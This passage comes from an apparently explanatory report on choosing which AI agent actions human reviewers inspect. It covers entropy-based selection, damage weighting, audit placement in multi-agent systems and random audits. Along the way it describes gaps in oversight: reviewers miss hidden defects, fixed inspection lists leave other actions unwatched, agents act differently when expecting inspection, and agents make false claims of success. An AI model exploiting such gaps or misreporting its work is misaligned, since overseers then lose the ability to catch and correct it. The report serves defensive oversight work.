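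The redefinition still discourages redundant inspections, as joint entropy does. Suppose each of the three groups has an independent 0.1 percent chance of having read a poisoned document that would make all its members act harmfully. All 60 actions are equally dangerous, so a ranking by danger cannot separate them, and inspecting six from a single group would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding the attack. After one action in a group is inspected, the group's other actions have no entropy left, so greedy selection moves to the other groups and raises the chance to about 0.3 percent.

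A second reply is to weight each action's entropy by the damage it could do. This fixes the coin-flip example but can cause new errors. Suppose action X causes 1,000 units of damage with probability 0.001, and action Y causes 20 units with probability 0.1. The weighted entropies are 11.4 for X and 9.4 for Y, so people inspect X, even though its expected damage is 1 unit and Y's is 2. Entropy is not proportional to probability, so multiplying it by damage exaggerates the rarest events. The total also depends on the order of selection. If two actions are copies of each other, with one bit of entropy each and weights of 1 and 10, the total is 1 when the lower-weighted copy is chosen first and 10 when the higher-weighted copy is.

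Adding expected damage to the joint entropy avoids both problems:

F(A) = H(A) + λ Σ p(i) d(i),

where p(i) is the probability that action i is harmful, d(i) is the damage it would do, and λ is the number of bits that people would trade for one unit of damage found. Krause and Guestrin point out that submodular functions stay submodular when someone adds them together with positive weights. They used this to choose sensors that work well on average at different times of day. The damage term is a plain sum, which is both monotone and submodular, so greedy selection keeps its 63 percent guarantee for F. But people have to choose λ, and no calculation will do it for them. With a large λ the rule becomes a ranking by expected damage, and entropy only breaks ties.

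A third reply is to restrict the candidates to actions that are hard to undo. In a sample of about a million tool calls, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 0.8 percent as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a log of 10,000 calls contains 80 such calls, and a person who inspects 20 calls can cover a quarter of them instead of 0.2 percent of the whole log. Entropy sampling would still favour the least predictable of the 80. The filter could also miss a series of reversible steps that together cause harm, because Claude made the classifications and judged each call separately.

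The last reply is to maximize information about a named target, such as whether anything harmful happened. Harmless coin flips that are independent of the target score zero. If the log has 100 independent actions, each harmful with probability 0.001, reading one gives only 0.0034 bits about the target, but that still ranks it above the coin flips. Each further clean reading is worth slightly more than the one before, so the usual guarantee for greedy selection does not apply. The target also has to include severity, or a trivial mistake will count as much as a disaster.

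Despite these replies, harmful actions are still too rare for people to find by reading alone. If each action has a 0.001 probability of being harmful, someone who reads 20 has a 2 percent chance of seeing a harmful one. An automated monitor can raise that chance. Suppose it flags 90 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones. A flagged action is then harmful with probability 8.3 percent, and 20 flagged entries contain 1.7 harmful actions on average. The flag also raises the entropy of the harm variable from 0.011 to 0.41 bits, so in this case the entries with the highest entropy are also the most suspicious. Harmful actions that the monitor misses remain as hard to find as before.

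### Auditing by unchecked exposure

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a greedy rule for choosing what to audit based on influence instead of uncertainty. The system checks a team of language-model agents while they work. It uses a directed graph to record which outputs fed into which others, and applies the rule before each round to choose where to place a limited number of audits.

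Each output gets a weight, the product of two numbers:

- the number of rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced it
- the number of outputs that depend on it, directly or indirectly, plus one for the output itself.

An output's exposure is the total weight of everything that reached it without passing through an audit. The rule places each audit where it most reduces the sum of exposures over all outputs.

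In a chain of five agents, all last audited in the previous round, the weights from first to last are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. An audit of the second agent removes a weight of 9 from each of the three agents after it, a reduction of 27. The corresponding figures for the first, third and fourth agents are 20, 24 and 14. Auditing the fifth removes nothing because no later agent depends on it. The rule therefore starts with the second agent, whereas greedy entropy selection on the earlier chain of five chose the two ends. (In the final round, Wang and colleagues require an audit of whichever agent produces the result.)

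The weights do not require probabilities, so the rule can run on a new workflow with no history, but it also ignores how likely an agent is to go wrong. The 63 percent guarantee does not cover the rule, because a second audit can be worth more after the first than it would have been alone. For example, if an output reaches a later agent by two routes, auditing one route still leaves the agent exposed to that output, and the weight is removed only when the second route is audited too.

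In the experiments, 20 percent of the agents had instructions to make the task fail by inserting false claims or corrupted results. The three tests covered coordination on a network (AgentsNet), 150 reasoning questions (BBH) and open-ended research proposals. PeerGuard, one of the comparison methods, has agents inspect one another in every round.

| Test | Score without attack | Under attack | With BRA-Audit | With PeerGuard | Tokens saved compared with PeerGuard |
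|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentsNet | 0.816 | 0.441 | 0.821 | 0.836 | 17% |
| BBH | 0.920 | 0.393 | 0.860 | 0.887 | 19% |
| Research | 0.897 | 0.377 | 0.902 | 0.908 | 19% |

BRA-Audit recovered most or all of the lost performance, using a total of 54,500 tokens on AgentsNet, 8,175 on BBH and 38,500 on the research task. Debate among several agents scored higher than BRA-Audit on all three tests but used 40 to 68 percent more tokens. TrinityGuard, a system of preassigned monitors, matched BRA-Audit's score on BBH with almost the same number of tokens but did worse on the other two tests.

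The comparison with random placement is the most useful one for human inspection. When both methods audited 40 percent of the candidates, BRA-Audit scored 0.86 on BBH and 0.90 on the research task, while random placement scored 0.82 on both. Their token use was within 3 percent of each other. Random placement achieved 91 percent of BRA-Audit's recovery on BBH and 85 percent on the research task. The gap on BBH is six questions out of 150, so a different set of questions could change it noticeably.

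When no agent was under attack, auditing more candidates led to more false alarms. Auditing 40 percent of them produced false alarms in 4.7 percent of BBH runs and 6 percent of research runs. Auditing every candidate raised these rates to 12 and 16 percent.

These results do not transfer directly to human reviewers, partly because the auditors were models and partly because each auditor reads the whole stretch of work since the previous audit point. Together, the audits cover everything upstream of any audit point, so the rule mainly determines where to divide the reading and how soon to catch an error, whereas maximum-entropy sampling determines what to leave unread. A person with time for only 20 of 200 entries could not read the stretches between them, but could use the exposure weight as d(i) in the combined score, as a rough estimate of how far the damage from an error would spread.

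### How much agent activity people review

Human reviewers see only a small part of what agents do. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 code changes that agents had proposed to popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61 percent had no recorded review. AI reviewers worked alone on most of the rest, and a person took part in reviewing only 16 percent of all the changes.

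Much of this reflects which projects use agents heavily. In projects that received changes from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in reviewing 30 percent of the agents' changes and 31 percent of the people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2 percent of those on people's changes.

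Review coverage of agent-written changes has been improving. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 34 percent of projects with such changes merged all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13 percent did by February 2026. These records show whether a review took place, but give little indication of how thorough it was.

Anthropic estimated that 73 percent of tool calls through its public interface had a person involved in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex. In its coding tool, Claude Code, new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users, which suggests they had moved from approving each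 step to watching for problems.

AI companies' own monitoring suggests a realistic inspection budget. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, says that about 50 agent trajectories a week reach manual review. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts over five months come to about 46 a week. In both cases, automated monitors select entries that look suspicious.

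### How reliably people review it

A dangerous action can still get past a person who reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one permission request in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The command was refused by 13.6 percent of the testers. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for the classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so people with something to lose might do better. But in ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of permission requests.

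Slower review catches more defects but still misses many. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers tasks in which a coding agent sometimes produced a hidden defect that passed the visible tests. The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. Of the confidence ratings they gave for failures, 79 percent were 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they did not. An hour allows about five reviews at the slower pace and ten at the faster one. This is a reason to prefer a shorter list of actions to inspect, although the study does not prove that extra time improves detection.

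Reviewers also seem more likely to catch a defect just after seeing a failure. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between, though these samples are small. If log readers behave the same way, a list of uncertain but harmless entries could leave them less alert when a harmful one arrives.

A better display may not help people catch more of an agent's mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to check a web-browsing agent's answers. Their accuracy was 73 percent with an ordinary record of the agent's steps and 77 percent with a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They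 were more confident in those mistakes with the redesigned display (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, which suggests reviewers should also see how an agent reached its result. In the browsing studies, however, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. An entry should therefore include both the agent's account of its steps and the evidence a reader needs to check the result independently.

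### Treating a reading as a noisy observation

The argument for maximum-entropy sampling assumes that a reader learns the exact value of each action. When readers make mistakes, the true actions X and the readings R are separate sets of variables. The aim is then to choose the set A that maximizes I(R_A; V), the information that the readings R_A of the actions in A give about all the true actions.

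This is the criterion that Krause and Guestrin used for noisy sensors, with the true actions as the hidden variables. Greedy selection therefore keeps its 63 percent guarantee if reviewers' mistakes are independent of one another given the true values. When each reading depends only on the action it describes, the rule chooses the action with the largest

H(R_i | R_A) − H(R_i | X_i).

The second term is the uncertainty that comes from the reader's mistakes. If a yes-or-no action has equal odds and people misread it 10 percent of the time, reading it gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information. An action with 80 to 20 odds that people always read correctly gives 0.722 bits, so it is the better one to read even though it is less uncertain.

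Misreading some agents also makes people's guesses about unread agents less accurate. In the example with three groups, where people read two agents per group, a 10 percent misreading rate raises the chance of a wrong guess about each unread agent from 9.5 to 17.6 percent. Including the misread agents, the expected number of agents people are wrong about almost doubles, from 5.1 to 10.1 out of 60.

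For harmful actions, missed detections matter more than the average error rate. Suppose a flagged action has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and reviewers never raise false alarms but miss 61 percent of harmful actions, the share of hidden defects that went unfixed in the programming study. After a reviewer approves the action, the probability of harm is still 6.3 percent. With the 86 percent miss rate from the permission study, it is 8.8 percent, so inspectors learn very little from the approval.

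A second reader would lower the 6.3 percent to 4.0 if the two readers' mistakes were independent, but would not lower it at all if they had the same blind spots. Shared blind spots and fatigue also break the independence condition, so the guarantee no longer holds. Teams can measure both problems by placing known errors in the list and recording who finds them, and they can put the highest-stakes entries first, before attention fades.

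### When the method is worth using

Maximum-entropy sampling suits a manager who has to describe a whole round of work or decide whether the agents still behave as they did last month. Someone looking for sabotage or a rare disaster should rank entries by the damage that inspecting each one is expected to uncover, using a monitor's alerts and allowing for the chance that a reviewer misses the problem.

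Most teams have both needs and can divide the budget. With 20 readings, they might read the 12 entries with the highest expected damage, then use greedy selection to pick the other eight, counting the first 12 as already chosen so that the eight come from parts of the log that the alerts did not cover.

Greedy selection is worth using only when the dependence among agents is strong and too uneven or complex for simple strata to capture. Before using it, a team can draw a sample from past rounds, stratified by model and prompt, and compare its joint entropy and wrong guesses with those of the greedy set. If the difference is smaller than the likely error in the estimates, stratified sampling is the better choice. It is also safer for a new workflow or just after a model update, when there are too few rounds to estimate probabilities.

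Reviewers need enough time to read each entry properly, and they must record only values they can judge accurately. If reviewers miss known errors in the list, a shorter list or a better monitor will help more than a better selection rule. Agents must also behave the same way whether or not they expect a particular action to be read.

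## Testing the selection and keeping part of it random

Inspectors can back-test a selection rule before they rely on it. They take past rounds in which the system recorded every action, hide all but the actions the rule would have chosen, predict the hidden ones, and compare the predictions with the record. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) uses published results in this way to compare rules for choosing which benchmark tasks to run on an AI agent. It covers 12 to 101 agents per benchmark, without running any of them again, and tests each rule with 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tasks selected. It scores estimates of the overall success rate separately from early detection of failures. Back-tests on action logs also need separate scores for predicting actions and for finding harmful ones, because a rule that predicts ordinary actions well may still miss the harmful ones.

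### Running the back-test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the runs by date. Fit the dependency graph and the tables to the earlier runs, and keep the later ones for testing.
2. Choose k actions with each selection rule, using only the earlier runs.
3. For each test round, enter the values of the chosen actions into the model and calculate the probabilities of the others.
4. Score the predictions, and count the harmful actions that each rule left unread.

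Inspectors should compare greedy entropy selection with four alternatives at the same budget: a random draw, a draw stratified by model and prompt, the actions with the most edges, and greedy selection by mutual information with the unread actions. They should use the same prediction model in step 3 for every rule, or the comparison will mix the effects of selection and prediction. They should repeat the two random draws many times and report the spread of results as well as the average, since greedy selection may help mainly by avoiding bad draws.

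If the model is right, its average log loss on the hidden actions equals the residual entropy it implies, so inspectors know what figure to expect. But the number of wrong guesses is easier to explain to a manager than log loss.

Measuring how many harmful actions a selection rule misses takes far more data. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a test of 100 rounds with 200 actions each contains about 20 harmful actions. A random tenth of the log would include two of these on average, and four or more about one time in seven, so catching four is very weak evidence that a rule does better than random selection.

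People must also decide which actions were harmful, and automated labels can mislead. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three automated judges of web-browsing agents. The judges recognized 84 to 88 percent of successes in the shortest third of the records but only 18 to 48 percent in the longest third. If a judge of harm had the same weakness, a back-test would miss harm in long records, whichever rule selected them.

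### What the results reveal

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores match the model, but wrong guesses come in clusters | A missing edge or hidden common cause | Find out which actions go wrong together |
| Log loss is much higher on test runs than on the runs used for fitting, even when both come from the same period | Too few runs | Merge categories or collect more runs |
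| Log loss jumps at a particular date | Drift, often after a model update | Start new tables |
| Greedy selection does no better than the stratified draw | The strata already capture the dependence | Use the stratified draw |
| Log loss is low, but many harmful actions go unread | Entropy is the wrong aim for finding harm | Rank part of the budget by expected damage |

A wrong graph is easy to overlook because the average results can still match the model's predictions. Suppose a model treats all 200 actions as independent when the agents are really in ten teams of 20, and everyone in a team copies the same choice. If greedy selection reads one whole team, the model predicts 180 bits of log loss and 90 wrong guesses for the other 180 actions, and both averages are exactly right. But if people guess "yes" for every unread action, they get each team entirely right or entirely wrong, so the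 number of wrong guesses has a standard deviation of 30, not the 6.7 that the model implies.

Fitting to too few runs raises the log loss on later runs, and so does drift. To tell which is responsible, inspectors can repeat the test with runs assigned to the fitting and test sets at random instead of by date. A gap caused by too few runs will remain, but one caused by drift will mostly disappear because both sets will now contain old and new behaviour.

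### Why some inspections must be random

A selection that passes the back-test still cannot show how often something goes wrong unless people trust the model. If they read the same 20 of the 200 actions every round and find no breaches, the other 180 could all be sound or all be breaches, so without a model the breach rate in the whole log could be anything from zero to 90 percent. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) makes a similar point about auditors who generate their own test cases. If those cases give a biased picture of real use, finding no failures does not show that there are none.

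A random draw gives every action a known chance of being read. Suppose people read 20 actions at random and find no breaches. If the breach rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

So 20 clean readings are consistent with a breach rate of up to about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For a single round of 200 actions, the limit is 26 breaches, or 13 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes 299 clean readings. The calculation also assumes that readers recognize every breach. If they miss 61 percent, as the programmers in the earlier study did with hidden defects, the limit after 20 clean readings rises to about 36 percent.

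The chances of being read need not be equal, as long as inspectors know them and none is zero. Ameur and colleagues use a standard estimator that starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the random readings:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ [m(i) + (R(i)/φ(i)) × (Y(i) − m(i))].

Here n is the number of actions, m(i) is the predicted probability that action i is a breach, and φ(i) is the chance that people read action i. R(i) is 1 if people read action i and 0 otherwise, and Y(i) is 1 if action i was a breach and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are wrong, as long as nobody used an action's own label to predict it.

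For example, a monitor flags 20 of 200 actions. The model gives each flagged action a 30 percent chance of being a breach and each of the others a 1 percent chance, for a total of 7.8 expected breaches. People read each flagged action with probability 1/2 and each unflagged action with probability 1/18. In one round, they read ten of each and find three breaches among the flagged actions and one among the unflagged. The three flagged breaches match the prediction, so they add no correction. The ten unflagged actions contain 0.9 more breaches than predicted. Because each was read with probability 1/18, this excess is multiplied by 18, which adds 16.2 to the estimate. The estimate is therefore 24 breaches, or 12 percent of all actions, whereas 20 percent of the actions read were breaches. A single round is very noisy, because one unflagged breach accounts for most of the estimate.

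This estimator also works best when uncertain actions are audited more often. The best audit probabilities are proportional to √(m(1 − m)), subject to a minimum, so an action with a 50 percent chance of being a breach gets five times the audit probability of one with a 1 percent chance, although its entropy is 12 times as large. But the gain from this targeting can be small. In one simulation by Ameur and colleagues, giving every case the same chance raised the variance by only 7.7 percent over the ideal allocation. A rule that first learned the allocation from a pilot sample saved almost nothing with 20,000 cases. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) reports that adaptive audits cut total cost by about 10 percent in a synthetic test. Most inspection teams can therefore use an equal-probability draw.

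Code should make the random draw. Ezaki and colleagues asked AI agents to pick about 1 percent of customer requests at random for human review. In one test, GPT-6 Sol picked 17 of 1,008 requests. All 17 were among the 18 requests whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1 percent of the possible range, so the choice was almost entirely predictable. In an earlier test, also with 1,008 requests, three other models picked four, two and none. When each request came with a random number, each of the four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases.

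### Splitting the budget

The size of the random share depends on how soon people need a useful limit on the breach rate.

| Random readings per round | Rounds without a breach before the limit falls to 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 150 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 15 |

Inspectors should draw the random actions first, from the whole log, and then run greedy selection with those actions already in the set. This keeps the random sample valid and lets greedy selection cover what it misses. In the earlier example with three groups of 20 agents and six readings, making two of the readings random loses no information, because the other four can still bring every group to two readings wherever the random ones fall. With three random readings, the final set loses information only when all three land in the same group, which happens 10 percent of the time and loses 0.09 bits. The loss is larger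 when a few entries carry much of the information.

Inspectors should base the simple estimate of the breach rate on the random readings alone, because including the greedily chosen ones would bias it.

### Using the random share to detect drift

Greedy selection rarely picks actions whose values the model predicts with near certainty, so it can miss a change in them. Suppose three-quarters of the actions in a log are routine, each with a 1 percent chance of an unusual value. Each has only 0.08 bits of entropy, so greedy selection skips them. After an update to the agents' underlying model, the chance rises to 20 percent, but the tables still give 1 percent, so greedy selection continues to skip these actions.

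Five random readings per round give 50 in ten rounds. If the actions are independent, the chance of finding three or more unusual values among those 50 is 0.6 percent under the old behaviour and 99 percent under the new. An alarm triggered by three unusual values would almost always catch this change within ten rounds. If the actions are dependent, unusual values come in clusters, and inspectors should set the alarm threshold by simulating whole rounds from past runs.

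Checking for an alarm after every reading raises the risk of a false alarm. Ameur and colleagues monitored 200 simulated streams of up to 3,000 cases each, recalculating ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals after every case. The intervals always contained the true rate in only 53.5 percent of the streams. Their alternative, a confidence sequence, always contained it in 99.5 percent, though its intervals were wider.

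A confidence sequence can test each candidate rate with an imaginary bettor, who starts with 1 unit and places bets that would be fair or unfavorable if that rate were correct. If the rate is correct, the bettor has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units, however often people check. The method therefore rejects any rate whose bettor reaches 20 units. To detect drift, inspectors can follow the bettor for the old rate and raise an alarm at 20 units.

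The guarantee requires a stable rate and independently drawn cases. Changing the model or prompt can change the rate, so inspectors should start a new sequence after each update and must not pool readings from before and after it.

### Choosing a set that suits several models

After an update, inspectors may have several plausible models and too little data to choose between them. In *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*, Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008) study how to choose one set of observations that does well under several objectives at once. In an agent log, each objective could be the set's joint entropy under a different dependency graph, and inspectors would choose the set of actions that makes the lowest of these entropies as large as possible.

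Ordinary greedy selection can fail badly at this. Suppose people can read two of four independent entries:

| Entry | Entropy under model 1 (bits) | Entropy under model 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reading W or X alone leaves the lower score at zero, so a greedy rule that tries to raise the lower score takes Y and then Z, for 0.2 bits. W and X together would give 1 bit under either model. *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, a conference paper on the same method by Krause, McMahan and colleagues, proves that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best worst-case score within the same budget.

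Their algorithm, SATURATE, allows a larger budget instead. It picks a target score, caps each model's score at the target, and greedily raises the average of the capped scores until every model reaches it. A binary search finds the highest target the budget allows. In the example, with a target of 1 bit, selecting W raises the average to 0.5, and adding X raises it to 1.

SATURATE is guaranteed to match the best worst-case score of any k entries if it may read up to αk entries. When scores are whole numbers, α is 1 plus the natural logarithm of the largest total score any single entry has across the models. In a test on rainfall at 167 locations, SATURATE reduced the largest prediction variance far more than greedy selection did, even though it was allowed no extra locations.

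If one model has much less total entropy than the others, its score may always be the lowest and determine the whole selection. Inspectors can avoid this by limiting the largest residual entropy instead, which requires only a different cap for each model. The method protects them only against the models they list, so they still need to choose part of the selection at random.

### When agents respond to inspection

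The calculations so far assume that agents act the same way whether or not people will read their actions. This assumption can fail if inspection has consequences, for example if developers use the findings in training or withdraw an agent's permissions. The choice of which actions to inspect then affects agents' future behaviour as well as what people learn about their past behaviour.

If breaking a rule brings a gain g and getting caught brings a loss F, an agent that maximizes its expected reward will comply when its chance of inspection is greater than g/F. Inspecting a fixed list of 20 out of 200 actions gives those 20 a chance of 1 and the rest a chance of 0. Once agents can predict the list, it doesn't deter violations in the other 180 actions. Drawing 20 actions at random gives every action a 10 percent chance of inspection, which is enough to deter violations if F is more than ten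 times g.

The information lost by selecting at random depends on how alike the actions are. With three groups of interchangeable agents, drawing two at random from each group gives every agent a 10 percent chance of selection and loses no joint entropy. The loss is larger in the earlier log with 181 copies of one choice and 19 independent actions, where greedy selection gets 20 bits. Giving each copy at least a 5 percent chance takes about nine readings on average, which leaves 11 for the independent actions and lowers the joint entropy to about 12 bits.

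Das, Yu and Zhang (*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, 2026) analyse the audit probabilities an authority should set when applicants for benefits or credit may lie. The authority announces a probability for each type of claim, and the applicants respond. If several stable patterns of reporting are possible, Das, Yu and Zhang assume the one worst for the authority.

In the paper's simplest example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and a false claim to the higher payment costs the applicant 4 if an audit catches it. An applicant of the lower type gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 − 4p on average by lying, where p is the audit probability for higher claims. Everyone tells the truth when p is above 1/4, and every applicant of the lower type lies when it is below. Raising p past 1/4 increases the authority's net benefit from about 0.25 to 1.875.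 The benefit is greatest just above 1/4 but drops sharply in the worst case at 1/4 itself, so no exact optimum exists.

The budget must be large enough to deter lying even when everyone lies. With 200 applicants, 26 audits are enough if everyone else is honest, because only 100 people then claim the higher payment. But if all 200 claim it, 26 audits cover only 13 percent of them, and applicants still gain by lying. Ruling out that outcome takes more than 50 audits.

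Das and colleagues also prove that changing the audit probabilities after seeing the overall mix of claims gives no advantage if penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments and no single applicant can affect the mix. Their model assumes very many applicants and audits that always expose a lie. They leave finite groups and unreliable audits to future work.

Their example shows that audits can deter lying even when they provide no information. When the policy works, every claim is true and the audits find nothing. If inspectors recorded only whether each claim was true, the claims would have zero entropy, so maximum-entropy sampling would assign no value to checking them, even though the lying would resume without those audits.

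*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies simulated learning agents that share a reward for completed tasks. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it, but the team then loses its reward for that task. Agents that stay silent risk a fine in random audits.

Large enough fines make reporting the best policy, but agents that have already learned silence may not discover this. Suppose each task has k witnesses that share one probability of silence, p, and decide independently. The team's expected reward is

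J(p) = Bp^k − Dp,

where B is the total reward for the unsafe tasks and D is the total expected cost of silence. With B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4, silence by everyone earns −0.5 and reporting by everyone earns zero. But when nearly all the agents are silent, one agent's report only loses the team reward, because the other witnesses still pay their fines. Training therefore pushes the team back towards silence whenever p is above 0.72. Removing this trap requires D to exceed kB, which is 4 in this case.

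The trap is easier to escape if witnesses of the same task learn separately. Once the fines are large enough for one group to start reporting, its reports stop some tasks, so the remaining groups have less to gain from silence. Casheekar and Tangirala turn this into a condition for placing audits. They tested it on small neural networks that had learned silence:

| Comparison at the same audit budget | Unsafe tasks completed |
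|---|---|
| Witnesses of the same task in separate networks | 51.2% |
| Same group sizes, members shuffled | 84.8% |
| Separate networks, audits placed by the condition (new graphs) | 57.4% |
| Separate networks, audits spread evenly (new graphs) | 99.98% |

Only 9 of 48 runs in the first row and 22 of 192 in the third recovered fully, meaning that the agents stopped almost all unsafe tasks and still completed at least 90 percent of legitimate ones. The method also needs an accurate record of who witnessed each task. When the record listed the wrong witnesses for 10 percent of the tasks, unsafe completions in the first setting rose from 51 to 66 percent. The paper does not test deployed AI agents.

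Spreading audits evenly worked worst here, although it is the simplest way to estimate a rate. In the first experiment, the allocation designed to deter silence left 40 to 51 of the 64 agents unaudited, so it gave no model-free estimate of their behaviour. A team that wants both deterrence and a rate estimate should give every action a small minimum chance of inspection and use the rest of the budget where it deters most.

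*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) describes an audit scheduler for personal AI agents whose budgets and permissions depend on verified results. The scheduler chooses among kinds of checks, such as a human review or an executable test, to maximize the chance that at least one catches a false claim. Two independent checks that each catch 60 percent of false claims catch 84 percent together. The scheduler then assigns the audits at random so that the agent cannot predict them.

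In a simulation, the full system reduced the share of claimed successes that were false from 33.3 to 11.5 percent. This is weak evidence for random audits, because Su did not compare them with predictable ones, and the share rose only to 13.7 percent without verification. In a test of two real models on 60 short tasks, false claims never exceeded 1.7 percent, so there was little to detect.

Teams can test whether inspection changes their agents' behaviour by randomly assigning each run a low or high inspection rate and telling the agents the rate. To compare the two groups, they read the same number of randomly chosen actions from every run. If breach rates or the dependence between actions differ between the groups, tables estimated at one rate will not be accurate at the other. The team then needs separate tables for each rate, and should choose the rate based on its effect on behaviour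 before using entropy to decide which actions to read.
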